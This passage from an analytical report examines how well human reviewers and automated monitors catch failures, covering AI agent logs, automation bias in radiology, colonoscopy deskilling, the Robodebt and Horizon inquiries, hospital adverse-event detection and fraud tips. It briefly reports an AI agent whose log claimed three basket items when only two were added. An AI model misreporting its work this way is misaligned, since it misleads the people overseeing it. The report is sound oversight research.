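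One participant asked an agent to add a pizza to an online basket. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two. The participant did not compare the log with the basket, even though both were on the same screen.

The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Another 12 people used it to look for errors in finished work. They found errors faster than with the original log (a standardised difference of 0.65, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large). But their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss because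 it is the opposite of what the designers wanted.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. This casts doubt on the idea that reviewers will do better by following an agent's process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that oversight has to happen while the system is running. The programmers' results support the point about outputs. But access to the process is not enough by itself, because a full log is too long to read closely and a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

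### Time, feedback and workload

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they needed to find the ones they missed. They also spent more of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%, against 43%), presumably reading or thinking, so an employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed would have been misled.

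After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. In the next three, they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, and their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to do extra checking, since more than 90% did some in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. This looks like an improvement in sensitivity, although practice may account for some of it.

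A reviewer at work rarely gets this kind of feedback. If she approves a bad output and nobody notices the error, the approval looks to her like another correct decision.

A visible failure can also make people more careful, but a single success afterwards may be enough to restore their trust. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after one in which the agent's code had failed the automatic check, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11. Only six people were in that second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

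Workload can affect both measures. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer may miss a problem because of a poor interface, too little time to see the relevant cue, or lapses in attention, motivation or training. All of these reduce sensitivity. Objecting also creates more work, so a busy person has a reason not to raise a doubt. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, a regular AI user admitted to being less attentive when rushing, because the work had to get done, even at lower quality.

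### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work would, and a reviewer who encounters an error every few minutes has good reason to stay suspicious. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six programming tasks. In the mammography experiment described below, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a missed error costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should object only when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

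*β* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*A* / *M*).

In the standard version of the theory, this corresponds to a response bias of *c* = ln(*β*) / *d′*. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer who follows this rule will catch the following shares of errors.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors caught if *d′* is 1 | Errors caught if *d′* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 42% | 74% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 46% |
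| 1 in 50 | Practically none | 17% |

When errors are rare and a reviewer's evidence is weak, most of her suspicions will be false alarms, and she is right to discount them. Rarity may partly explain why Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but fatigue would have the same effect, and that experiment can't separate the two.

Even when errors are rare, a reviewer should object often if missing one is harmful enough. If one output in 50 is wrong but a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer with a *d′* of 1 should object often enough to catch about 70% of errors. She will also object to about 32% of correct outputs. An organisation that wants her to catch the errors has to accept those false alarms without treating her as a nuisance.

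### Why expertise helps in some studies

Two studies of medical images grouped participants by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

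In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features that resemble an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with a right suggestion | The same, with a wrong suggestion | Harmless brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same, with a false AI mark |
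|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Readers at all three levels did about equally well when the AI was right and differed only when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its overseers by their accuracy with a working tool could not have told these groups apart.

In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion, while those in the aneurysm study were not swayed. The kind of judgment involved may explain the difference. On a brain scan, the AI marks a particular structure, which an expert may recognise as a harmless variant. A BI-RADS rating is a position on a scale, so an expert who would have chosen the next category may have little reason to reject the suggestion. The difference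 could also be chance, because each figure for the brain scans is based on only 30 readings.

Skill in the underlying task also helped the programmers. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who regularly handed multi-step work to an AI agent were not detectably better at finding its mistakes.

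General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions. The doctors who received errors did significantly worse, averaging 73.3% against 84.9% according to the newsletter AI-Rx, which also reports that three of the six cases contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the group that received errors scored about 23 points lower on them.

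The trial compared flawed AI advice with good AI advice and had no group working unaided, so it doesn't establish that the doctors would have done better without AI. It does suggest that knowing AI makes mistakes is of limited use for finding a particular mistake. A general warning can make a doctor more suspicious, but to tell which answer is wrong, she needs to know enough about medicine or the patient to reach her own answer.

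Expertise helps people recognise errors when it gives them an independent judgment to compare with the machine's. It helps much less when experts do the task poorly themselves, such as predicting which children will come to harm. This may explain most of the differences between the studies. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often adopt AI because it should decide better than their experts, and then ask the same experts to oversee it. In the research it reviews, training overseers or showing them the system's confidence in each answer has had inconsistent results.

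### Whether people lose the skill

If reviewers are useful because they judge independently, a tool that erodes their judgment would gradually remove the organisation's protection against the tool's errors. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study of doctors who began using such software. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

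This study compared two periods, and something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

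| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's skill from the first period to the last.

The Norwegian study found no clear fall, but it would probably have detected one as large as that in the 2025 study, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For all 13 Norwegian doctors together, before adjustment for patients, the odds ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The two studies counted slightly different things, however, and a smaller fall remains possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the evidence about this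 group is limited.

Most of the Norwegian doctors used the software for only about a hundred to a few hundred procedures, and they knew they would have to work without it again. Staff who use AI every day for years, and don't expect to work without it, could respond differently. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

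Neither colonoscopy study shows what happens to people who never learn to do the work unaided, since even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise don't know whether call workers who joined Allegheny County after it adopted the tool would resist bad scores as well as their longer-serving colleagues did.

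## Whether people who raise a concern are believed

Someone who recognises an error at work still has to convince colleagues, who may doubt her or prefer not to know. Two public inquiries examined this problem, one into Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts automatically, and one into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which kept the accounts of local branches. Neither was modern AI, since Robodebt applied a fixed rule and Horizon was accounting software. They therefore offer little evidence about how easily staff can spot a language model's mistakes, but better evidence about how organisations treat people who contradict a computer. Modern AI may make those people's position harder. A Robodebt officer could use payslips and a calculator to show that a debt was wrong, but a fault that appears in one session in a thousand is difficult to reproduce for a sceptical manager.

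### How Robodebt produced debts

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme averaged a person's annual pay from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the pay they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had not under-reported their income, or repay the difference in benefits.

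Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months of work, then had no income and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaged over the year, that is $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate that the student had failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although every report was accurate.

In 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The New Daily (2023) reported that the government eventually wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

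### Who objected, and what happened

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Several of its officials opposed the proposal from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of the objections, and the Attorney-General's Department's summary records what became of them.

| Date | Who objected | Grounds | What followed |
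|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | David Mason, an acting director at Social Services | The law assesses income fortnight by fortnight | Human Services kept developing the proposal |
| January 2015 | Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager at Social Services | Averaging was probably unlawful, and inaccurate | Human Services took the word "averaging" out of its draft brief to the minister |
| Early 2016 to early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services | Staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed | She took her concerns up to the head of the department, who did not engage with them |
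| March 2017 | The tribunal that hears welfare appeals | An average was not enough evidence of a debt | The department did not appeal, and carried on |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | Draft advice against the scheme's legality | Social Services paid the bill and never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Averaged tax data could not by itself prove an overpayment | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

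Five years passed between Mason's email and that last decision, and the scheme closed altogether in June 2020.

Whitecross and his colleagues had the credibility that supporters of staff detection ask for. They were specialists, some were senior, and their department owned the legislation. They still lost the argument, as OpenAI's testers did over GPT-4o. Disbelief does not seem to be the reason. Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who handled the proposal, told the Royal Commission that he had always understood the other department's message. He forwarded its objections to colleagues under the words "DO NOT FORWARD". The brief that the minister signed in February 2015 said that the plan needed new legislation, but the version that a Cabinet committee approved in March did not explicitly mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

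The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the Cabinet submission was being prepared. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The Royal Commission had also referred four other people, including Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015, but the Anti-Corruption Commission found that none of them had engaged in corrupt conduct.

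Taylor had much less standing but had seen the files. In early 2016 she wrote that staff were being asked to "commit a fraudulent act". She raised her concerns with the compliance help desk, her supervisor, an assistant director and a director. In January 2017 Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income, and Taylor replied that it had changed dramatically. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns. Taylor retired in July 2017, according to The Canberra Times.

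Her colleagues fared no better. Luke Baker, who reviewed contested decisions, said the basis for the debts seemed "bizarre or magical", because the explanation that used to come with a debt was missing. Bannister, in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, reports that staff who raised concerns were told "over and over" that the system was working as intended. It was working as Human Services intended, since the department had always meant to use averages. But Cabinet had approved a proposal that it was told would not change how income was assessed, so the system departed from what the government had agreed to.

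The promised savings help to explain why nobody stopped the scheme. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion. The scheme delivered about $406 million and cost about $971 million to build, run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million. Until those totals were known, anyone who accepted the legal objection would also have had to tell ministers that the promised savings were gone.

The Solicitor-General's opinion stopped the averaging, although departmental lawyers had said much the same in 2014. This is some evidence that a person's standing matters. Even so, the opinion took 35 days to reach the minister and 44 to reach Social Services. The question reached the Solicitor-General because a welfare recipient, Ms Masterton, had taken her case to the Federal Court in February 2019, and the government's lawyers thought she had good prospects and recommended senior advice. It's impossible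 to tell from this one case how much the decision to stop averaging was due to his standing and how much to the risk of losing in court.

The Commission cautioned that the employees it heard from might not represent staff in general. Like the reviews of AI incidents, Robodebt can't show how often organisations ignore warnings.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches under contract. From around 2000 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. Many reported that it showed cash shortfalls they couldn't explain. Some rang the helpline and were told that nobody else had this trouble. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

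The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in the software had produced illusory gains and losses, and that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this. This was true of both the version introduced in 2010 and its predecessor. The prosecutions ran from 2000 to the autumn of 2013. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted.

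Courts had little reason to side with the accused. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of Horizon's faults. A sub-postmaster could say that the figure on the screen was wrong but could not see how Horizon had calculated it. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it could charge someone without first persuading an outsider. Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and had done so.

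The Inquiry has not yet fully explained why this lasted so long. Its first volume covers the human cost and compensation, and its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, left the detailed evidence on who knew what for a later volume. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report and described even that as unlikely.

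A sub-postmaster accused of stealing has an obvious motive to blame the computer, so one denial is weak evidence. A large number of them is much stronger, provided that the organisation admits the computer could be at fault. In the language of odds:

odds of a fault after the reports = odds before × (how much likelier each report is if there is a fault)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of independent reports. Suppose the Post Office had started with a 1% chance that Horizon was inventing shortfalls, and thought each complaint only twice as likely if it was. Seven complaints would raise the chance to 56% and ten would raise it to 91%. But if it had started from zero, no number of complaints would have moved it. That is close to what Williams found. The Post Office, in words that RTÉ quotes from the report, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

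The helpline made this worse. If each caller hears that nobody else has the problem, callers can't put their reports together, and the organisation, which could, has chosen not to. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its present chair, Nigel Railton, has accepted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

A similar failure occurred at the Dutch tax authority. It wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, in some cases after an automated risk model had selected them for checks. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Like the Australian lawyers, Palmen was an expert whose job was to give such advice, but her superiors did not follow it. The memo became public only in 2020.

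### Who speaks up, and who gets a hearing

Many people who notice a problem say nothing, so those who report one are a selected group. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some time kept a concern from their boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Staff spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to it, largely because they felt safe doing so, and the manager's behaviour had the most effect on the best performers. If the same holds for concerns about AI systems, a dismissive manager loses the most valuable reports, which are those from the best staff.

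Managers also respond to how a concern is put. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less likely to support their ideas. A report that an AI system is misaligned is nearly always a challenge, often to a project that the manager sponsored. Taylor's message that the department was collecting money people didn't owe was a very strong challenge. None of these studies concerned AI, and restaurants differ greatly from software teams, but the social risk to the employee seems much the same.

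The journalist Chris Johnson (2023) reports that many staff made their submissions to the Robodebt Royal Commission anonymously because they feared repercussions, even though the scheme had been over for years. An official taskforce later found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. Twelve of the breaches were Campbell's, and SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that these included creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly.

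Bad news also stopped at middle levels. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed. Staff drafted a brief to Campbell on the results, but Withnell decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not tell whether she learned the results some other way or her staff were afraid to tell her.

### When the trusted person is wrong

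A source's credibility can lead people to believe a false reassurance as well as a true warning, and in Robodebt it may have helped the reassurance more. By early 2017 newspapers and welfare groups were attacking the scheme, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services asked one of the lawyers behind its adverse 2014 advice to reconsider the question, and she now advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her and that the new advice was wrong.

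Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, then signed a letter telling the Ombudsman that the scheme complied with the law. He didn't know about the 2014 advice and didn't ask. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight in his April 2017 report, and both departments later cited the report in the scheme's defence, including the assurance that Pratt himself had supplied. When Michael Keenan became minister that December, officials told him that the legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's accuracy.

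The odds calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a scheme is unlawful and asks a lawyer. A frank lawyer would clear 95% of lawful schemes and 20% of unlawful ones, so her approval should lower the chance to about 8%. A lawyer who is afraid of her superiors might clear the same share of lawful schemes but 80% of unlawful ones, so her approval should lower it only to 27%. If two more officials just repeat her approval, the chance stays at 27%, but a minister who takes all three for frank and separate opinions will put it at 0.4%.

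Renée Leon took over Human Services after Campbell. She asked her chief counsel, Annette Musolino, more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino said it was. The Royal Commission thought Leon's reliance on her was reasonable at that stage. It also thought Musolino was in a difficult position, because frank advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why she hadn't given it in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct. In March 2019 Leon told the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed a section on legality from his next report.

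Morrison says he, too, relied on advice. "The departmental advice and warranties provided to ministers were wrong," he said after the anti-corruption findings, according to AAP. The Royal Commission criticised him for not asking why the brief he had signed said legislation was needed but the later proposal said it wasn't.

Organisations that deploy AI will face the same difficulty whenever the person best placed to vouch for a system is the one who chose or built it. It's more useful to ask that person what they checked than how confident they are. Asking Pratt this would have shown that he had checked nothing.

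### What staff stand to gain or lose

Managers sometimes have good reason to discount what staff tell them about a system. The call-centre workers at the Commonwealth Bank were right about the volume of calls, but their jobs depended on it. An employee who dislikes a new tool can also mislead managers with true reports, by describing its failures and leaving out its successes.

Staff can also exploit a system's flaws instead of reporting them. In an opinion piece for the operations research society INFORMS, *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to "Game the System"?* (2025), Samuele Murtinu argues that employees learn what an opaque algorithm rewards and then shape the data it collects about them. His example is Uber drivers who logged off together so that the app would raise fares. People who do this have often found a real flaw and understand it better than head office does,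 but they profit from keeping it to themselves. Teams that use AI to do the same work with less effort have a similar reason not to report how well or badly it performs. Murtinu offers no data on how common this is. His remedy, bonuses for teams that outperform other teams, could easily make staff even less willing to admit that their system is going wrong.

In Robodebt, it was mostly in people's own interest to stay silent. Taylor gained nothing by objecting. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at Human Services, told the Royal Commission he had raised concerns in 2017, and he had no obvious reason to invent them. A manager could usefully ask whether the person raising a concern would be better off saying nothing. If so, the concern deserves more weight, though it could still be mistaken.

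### What the law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act tries to give human overseers legal backing. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that an overseer can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer that has reason to think a system poses a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. After a postponement in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

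The Act might not have covered Robodebt. It applies to AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, but its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing an annual salary by 26 is such a rule.

Other laws protect the person who reports. The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to reports of its own breaches. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on critical safety risks at the developers of the most advanced models. The largest of those developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report. But the California law covers reports of catastrophic dangers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and of breaches of the law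 itself. It wouldn't cover a loan officer who suspects that her bank's model is turning down sound applicants, though more general employment law might.

All of these protect the act of reporting, but Taylor did report, repeatedly. She needed someone outside the chain of command who had to answer her. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, with a process for managers to review it and respond. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

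### Whether formal authority would have changed the outcome

The power to override individual outputs would probably not have changed much for frontline staff at Human Services. The department tried something similar in 2017, when it added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from averages. Averaging was still used in between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. Officers could check a case but could not change the method. An overseer with the Article 14 power to override a particular output could have spared the people whose files she opened, but the rule would still have applied to everyone else.

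If Whitecross or his superiors at Social Services had been able to block the proposal in January 2015 until Parliament changed the law, it would very likely have stalled, because the case for it depended on quick savings. The Royal Commission's milder remedy would have departments attach any legal advice on the need for legislation when they circulate a budget proposal, so that other officials and ministers can see it. A veto would have helped much less by 2017, when the department was defending the scheme and withholding its own 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had the formal power to investigate but still reached the wrong conclusion, because he depended on the two departments for his information.

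Sub-postmasters were contractors with no access to Horizon's central records, so they could not realistically have been given formal authority over the system. Many of them could have been saved by a rule that the Post Office had to prove a disputed shortfall was real, with Fujitsu's error logs open to an independent expert, before it could demand the money or prosecute. That rule would have changed the result even if the Post Office's opinion of the people who complained had stayed the same. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's agents continue on 27 June 2026 needed a different remedy, because they believed the alert and apparently had the power to act on it, but judged that they didn't need to.

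## What fields that measured both channels found

Inquiries and incident reviews begin with a failure that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't show how many failures a channel misses. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured this more directly in hospitals by comparing the *adverse events* that staff report with those that a systematic search finds among the same patients. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness.

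### Drug injuries on nine hospital units

Jha, Kuperman and colleagues (1998), in *Identifying Adverse Drug Events*, used three methods to look for injuries from drugs on nine medical and surgical units of one hospital over eight months. A computer program searched patients' data for warning signs, such as an order for the antidote naloxone, and a trained reviewer read the flagged patients' records. Other reviewers read charts intensively without knowing what the program had flagged. The researchers also encouraged nurses and pharmacists to report events they noticed.

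| | Computer monitor | Chart review | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events found | 275 | 398 | 23 |
| Share of the 617 events found by any method | 45% | 65% | 4% |
| Staff time per week | 11 hours | 55 hours | 5 hours |
| Staff time per event found (approximate) | 1.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 7.5 hours |

Staff reporting did very badly, even when staff were encouraged to report. But the most productive method, chart review, also relied on people, who differed from the nurses in that they had been assigned to look for events. The study is strong evidence that systematic search works better than waiting for reports, but much weaker evidence that software works better than people, although the software took less than a third as much staff time per event found as chart review.

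The monitor and the chart reviewers had only 76 events in common. The three methods' counts add up to 696, which is 79 more than the 617 distinct events, and those 76 shared events account for all but 3 of the difference. So at least 20 of the 23 staff reports concerned events that neither of the other methods found, though these made up only about 3% of the total.

The methods also found different kinds of event. According to *Adverse Event Analysis*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the monitor in this study was better at finding injuries that change a laboratory result, such as kidney failure, and chart review was better at finding injuries that appear mainly as symptoms, such as confusion. The difference arises because such monitors rely on rules. A typical rule looks for a patient who is taking the blood thinner Coumadin and has also received vitamin K, which counteracts it.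 Confusion leaves no comparable signal unless a nurse writes it down and somebody reads the note.

Ferranti, Horvath, Cozart and colleagues (2008), in *A multifaceted approach to safety*, found a similar division at Duke University Hospital. Over seven months, computer surveillance detected 710 adverse drug events and voluntary staff reports identified 205, with very little overlap. Surveillance gave the hospital a rate it could track, and most of the harm it found from high-risk drugs involved diabetes medicines. Staff reports showed where errors had occurred, such as in ordering, giving or omitting a drug. A hospital trying to prevent further injuries would need both kinds of information.

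Staff at Duke also reported far more events relative to the software, about one for every 3.5 computer detections, compared with one for every 12 in the earlier study. A better reporting system or a looser definition of an event could explain the difference. In either case, 4% is not a fixed limit on what staff will report.

### When the software was the weak method

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events, using 795 patient records from three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. In structured record review, trained staff searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order to stop a drug, and investigated any they found. A physician made the final decision. The automated method used a set of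 government indicators to scan the codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. The third method was each hospital's voluntary reporting system.

| | Structured record review | Automated indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events found (393 in total) | 354 | 35 | 4 |
| Deaths among those events (8 in total) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patients with an event whom the method identified, at one hospital | 94.9% | 5.8% | 0% |

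Here the software missed nearly as much as the staff did. Classen and colleagues also tried a more comprehensive automated system, with a longer list of codes, at one hospital, and it did much better. It identified 46.6% of the patients with an event, though it also wrongly flagged 9.9% of the others, up from 1.5%. Both systems used the same kind of data, so most of the difference must come from what they were designed to detect.

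The counts in the first row add up to exactly 393. Either no two methods found the same event, in which case the record reviewers missed four of the eight deaths, or each event was recorded under only one method even if others also found it. The published counts don't show which, so the study can't be used to work out the overlap.

The comparison also favoured record review, because the figures in the last row measure each method against a fuller reading of the same patients' records. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study. Still, bias of that kind could hardly explain the difference between four reports and hundreds. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2024) found a similar gap with a trigger list for a single class of drugs. The triggers gave an event rate of about 29%, while spontaneous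 reports at the same hospital gave 0.77%.

### Language models that read the notes

The automated methods in these older studies used orders, test results and codes. But *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026), a review that includes 26 studies of clinical notes, points out that much important information about drug safety exists only in the text that clinicians write. Language models can read that text, so they can look for symptoms that only chart reviewers used to find.

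*Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025) describes a system that cut the time needed to review about 9,000 patients' records from roughly nine weeks to ten minutes. In a separate prospective comparison, language models detected about 95% of the encounters with an adverse event and correctly cleared about 94% of those without one, but only about 15% of their alerts were correct.

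Those three figures are consistent only if adverse events occurred in about 11 of every 1,000 encounters. The models would catch about ten of those 11 and raise about 59 false alarms. The review recommends using their output to choose which records a person should read, which is also how the 1998 monitor worked. That monitor's precision rose from 16% in the first eight weeks to 23% in the last eight, after the researchers adjusted its rules.

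### Why fraud examiners credit tips

Figures on fraud seem to contradict the hospital studies. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of the "Report to the Nations" by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), analysed 2,402 cases in which people had used their jobs to steal from or cheat their employers. Examiners had investigated the cases between January 2024 and September 2025 and described how each was first detected.

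Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, and automated monitoring of transactions or data only 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds. Most of the other tips came from customers, suppliers or anonymous sources.

Staff caught 24% of the frauds that somebody detected, and monitors caught 3%. Recall would be their share of all the frauds that took place, including those nobody detected. The two shares can differ widely. At the hospital that Jha and colleagues studied, voluntary reports from staff identified 23 drug injuries out of at least 617, so staff recall was at most 4%. If the hospital had relied on voluntary reports alone, as most hospitals did then, it would have known about only those 23 injuries, and staff would have found 100% of the known cases.

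A channel's recall is its share of detected frauds multiplied by the proportion of all frauds that anyone detects. If that proportion is half, tips catch about 21% of frauds and automated monitoring catches 1.5%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and ACFE accepts that its data don't represent every fraud.

The unknown proportion affects both channels equally, though, so it can't explain why tips exposed 14 times as many cases as monitoring. This may be partly because many of the victims had little monitoring. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 82% of the organisations surveyed used some kind of data analytics against fraud, but only about half used the most common techniques, such as software that flags unusual transactions. If half of the fraud cases came from organisations with such software, it would have exposed about 6% of the cases there, still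 far below the 43% exposed by tips.

The way examiners record cases also understates what monitors can detect. Examiners attribute each fraud to whatever exposed it first, even if a monitor would have flagged it a week later. If software blocks a false invoice before anyone pays it, examiners may never have a case to investigate. Monitoring seems to have exposed the frauds it caught sooner than tips did, after a median of seven months compared with 12.

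Even after these allowances, the fraud figures are good evidence that colleagues, customers and suppliers find schemes that transaction monitoring misses. They don't show how many schemes go undetected by both people and monitoring. They also offer some support for giving people a hotline for reporting. Organisations with a hotline detected frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without, but well-run organisations may be more likely to have hotlines and also catch fraud quickly for other reasons.

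### Estimating what both channels missed

*Capture–recapture* is a way of estimating a total from two incomplete searches. To count the fish in a lake, for example, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for failures. Suppose a monitor finds *n*₁ cases, staff find *n*₂, and *m* cases appear on both lists. If the two channels are independent, staff should find the same share of the monitor's cases as they find of all *N* cases:

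*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a monitor finds 90 cases of misbehaviour by an AI system, staff find 20, and 12 cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 90 × 20 / 12 = 150. The monitor's recall is then 90/150, or 60%, and the staff's is 20/150, or 13%. Together they found 98 different cases, which leaves about 52 undetected.

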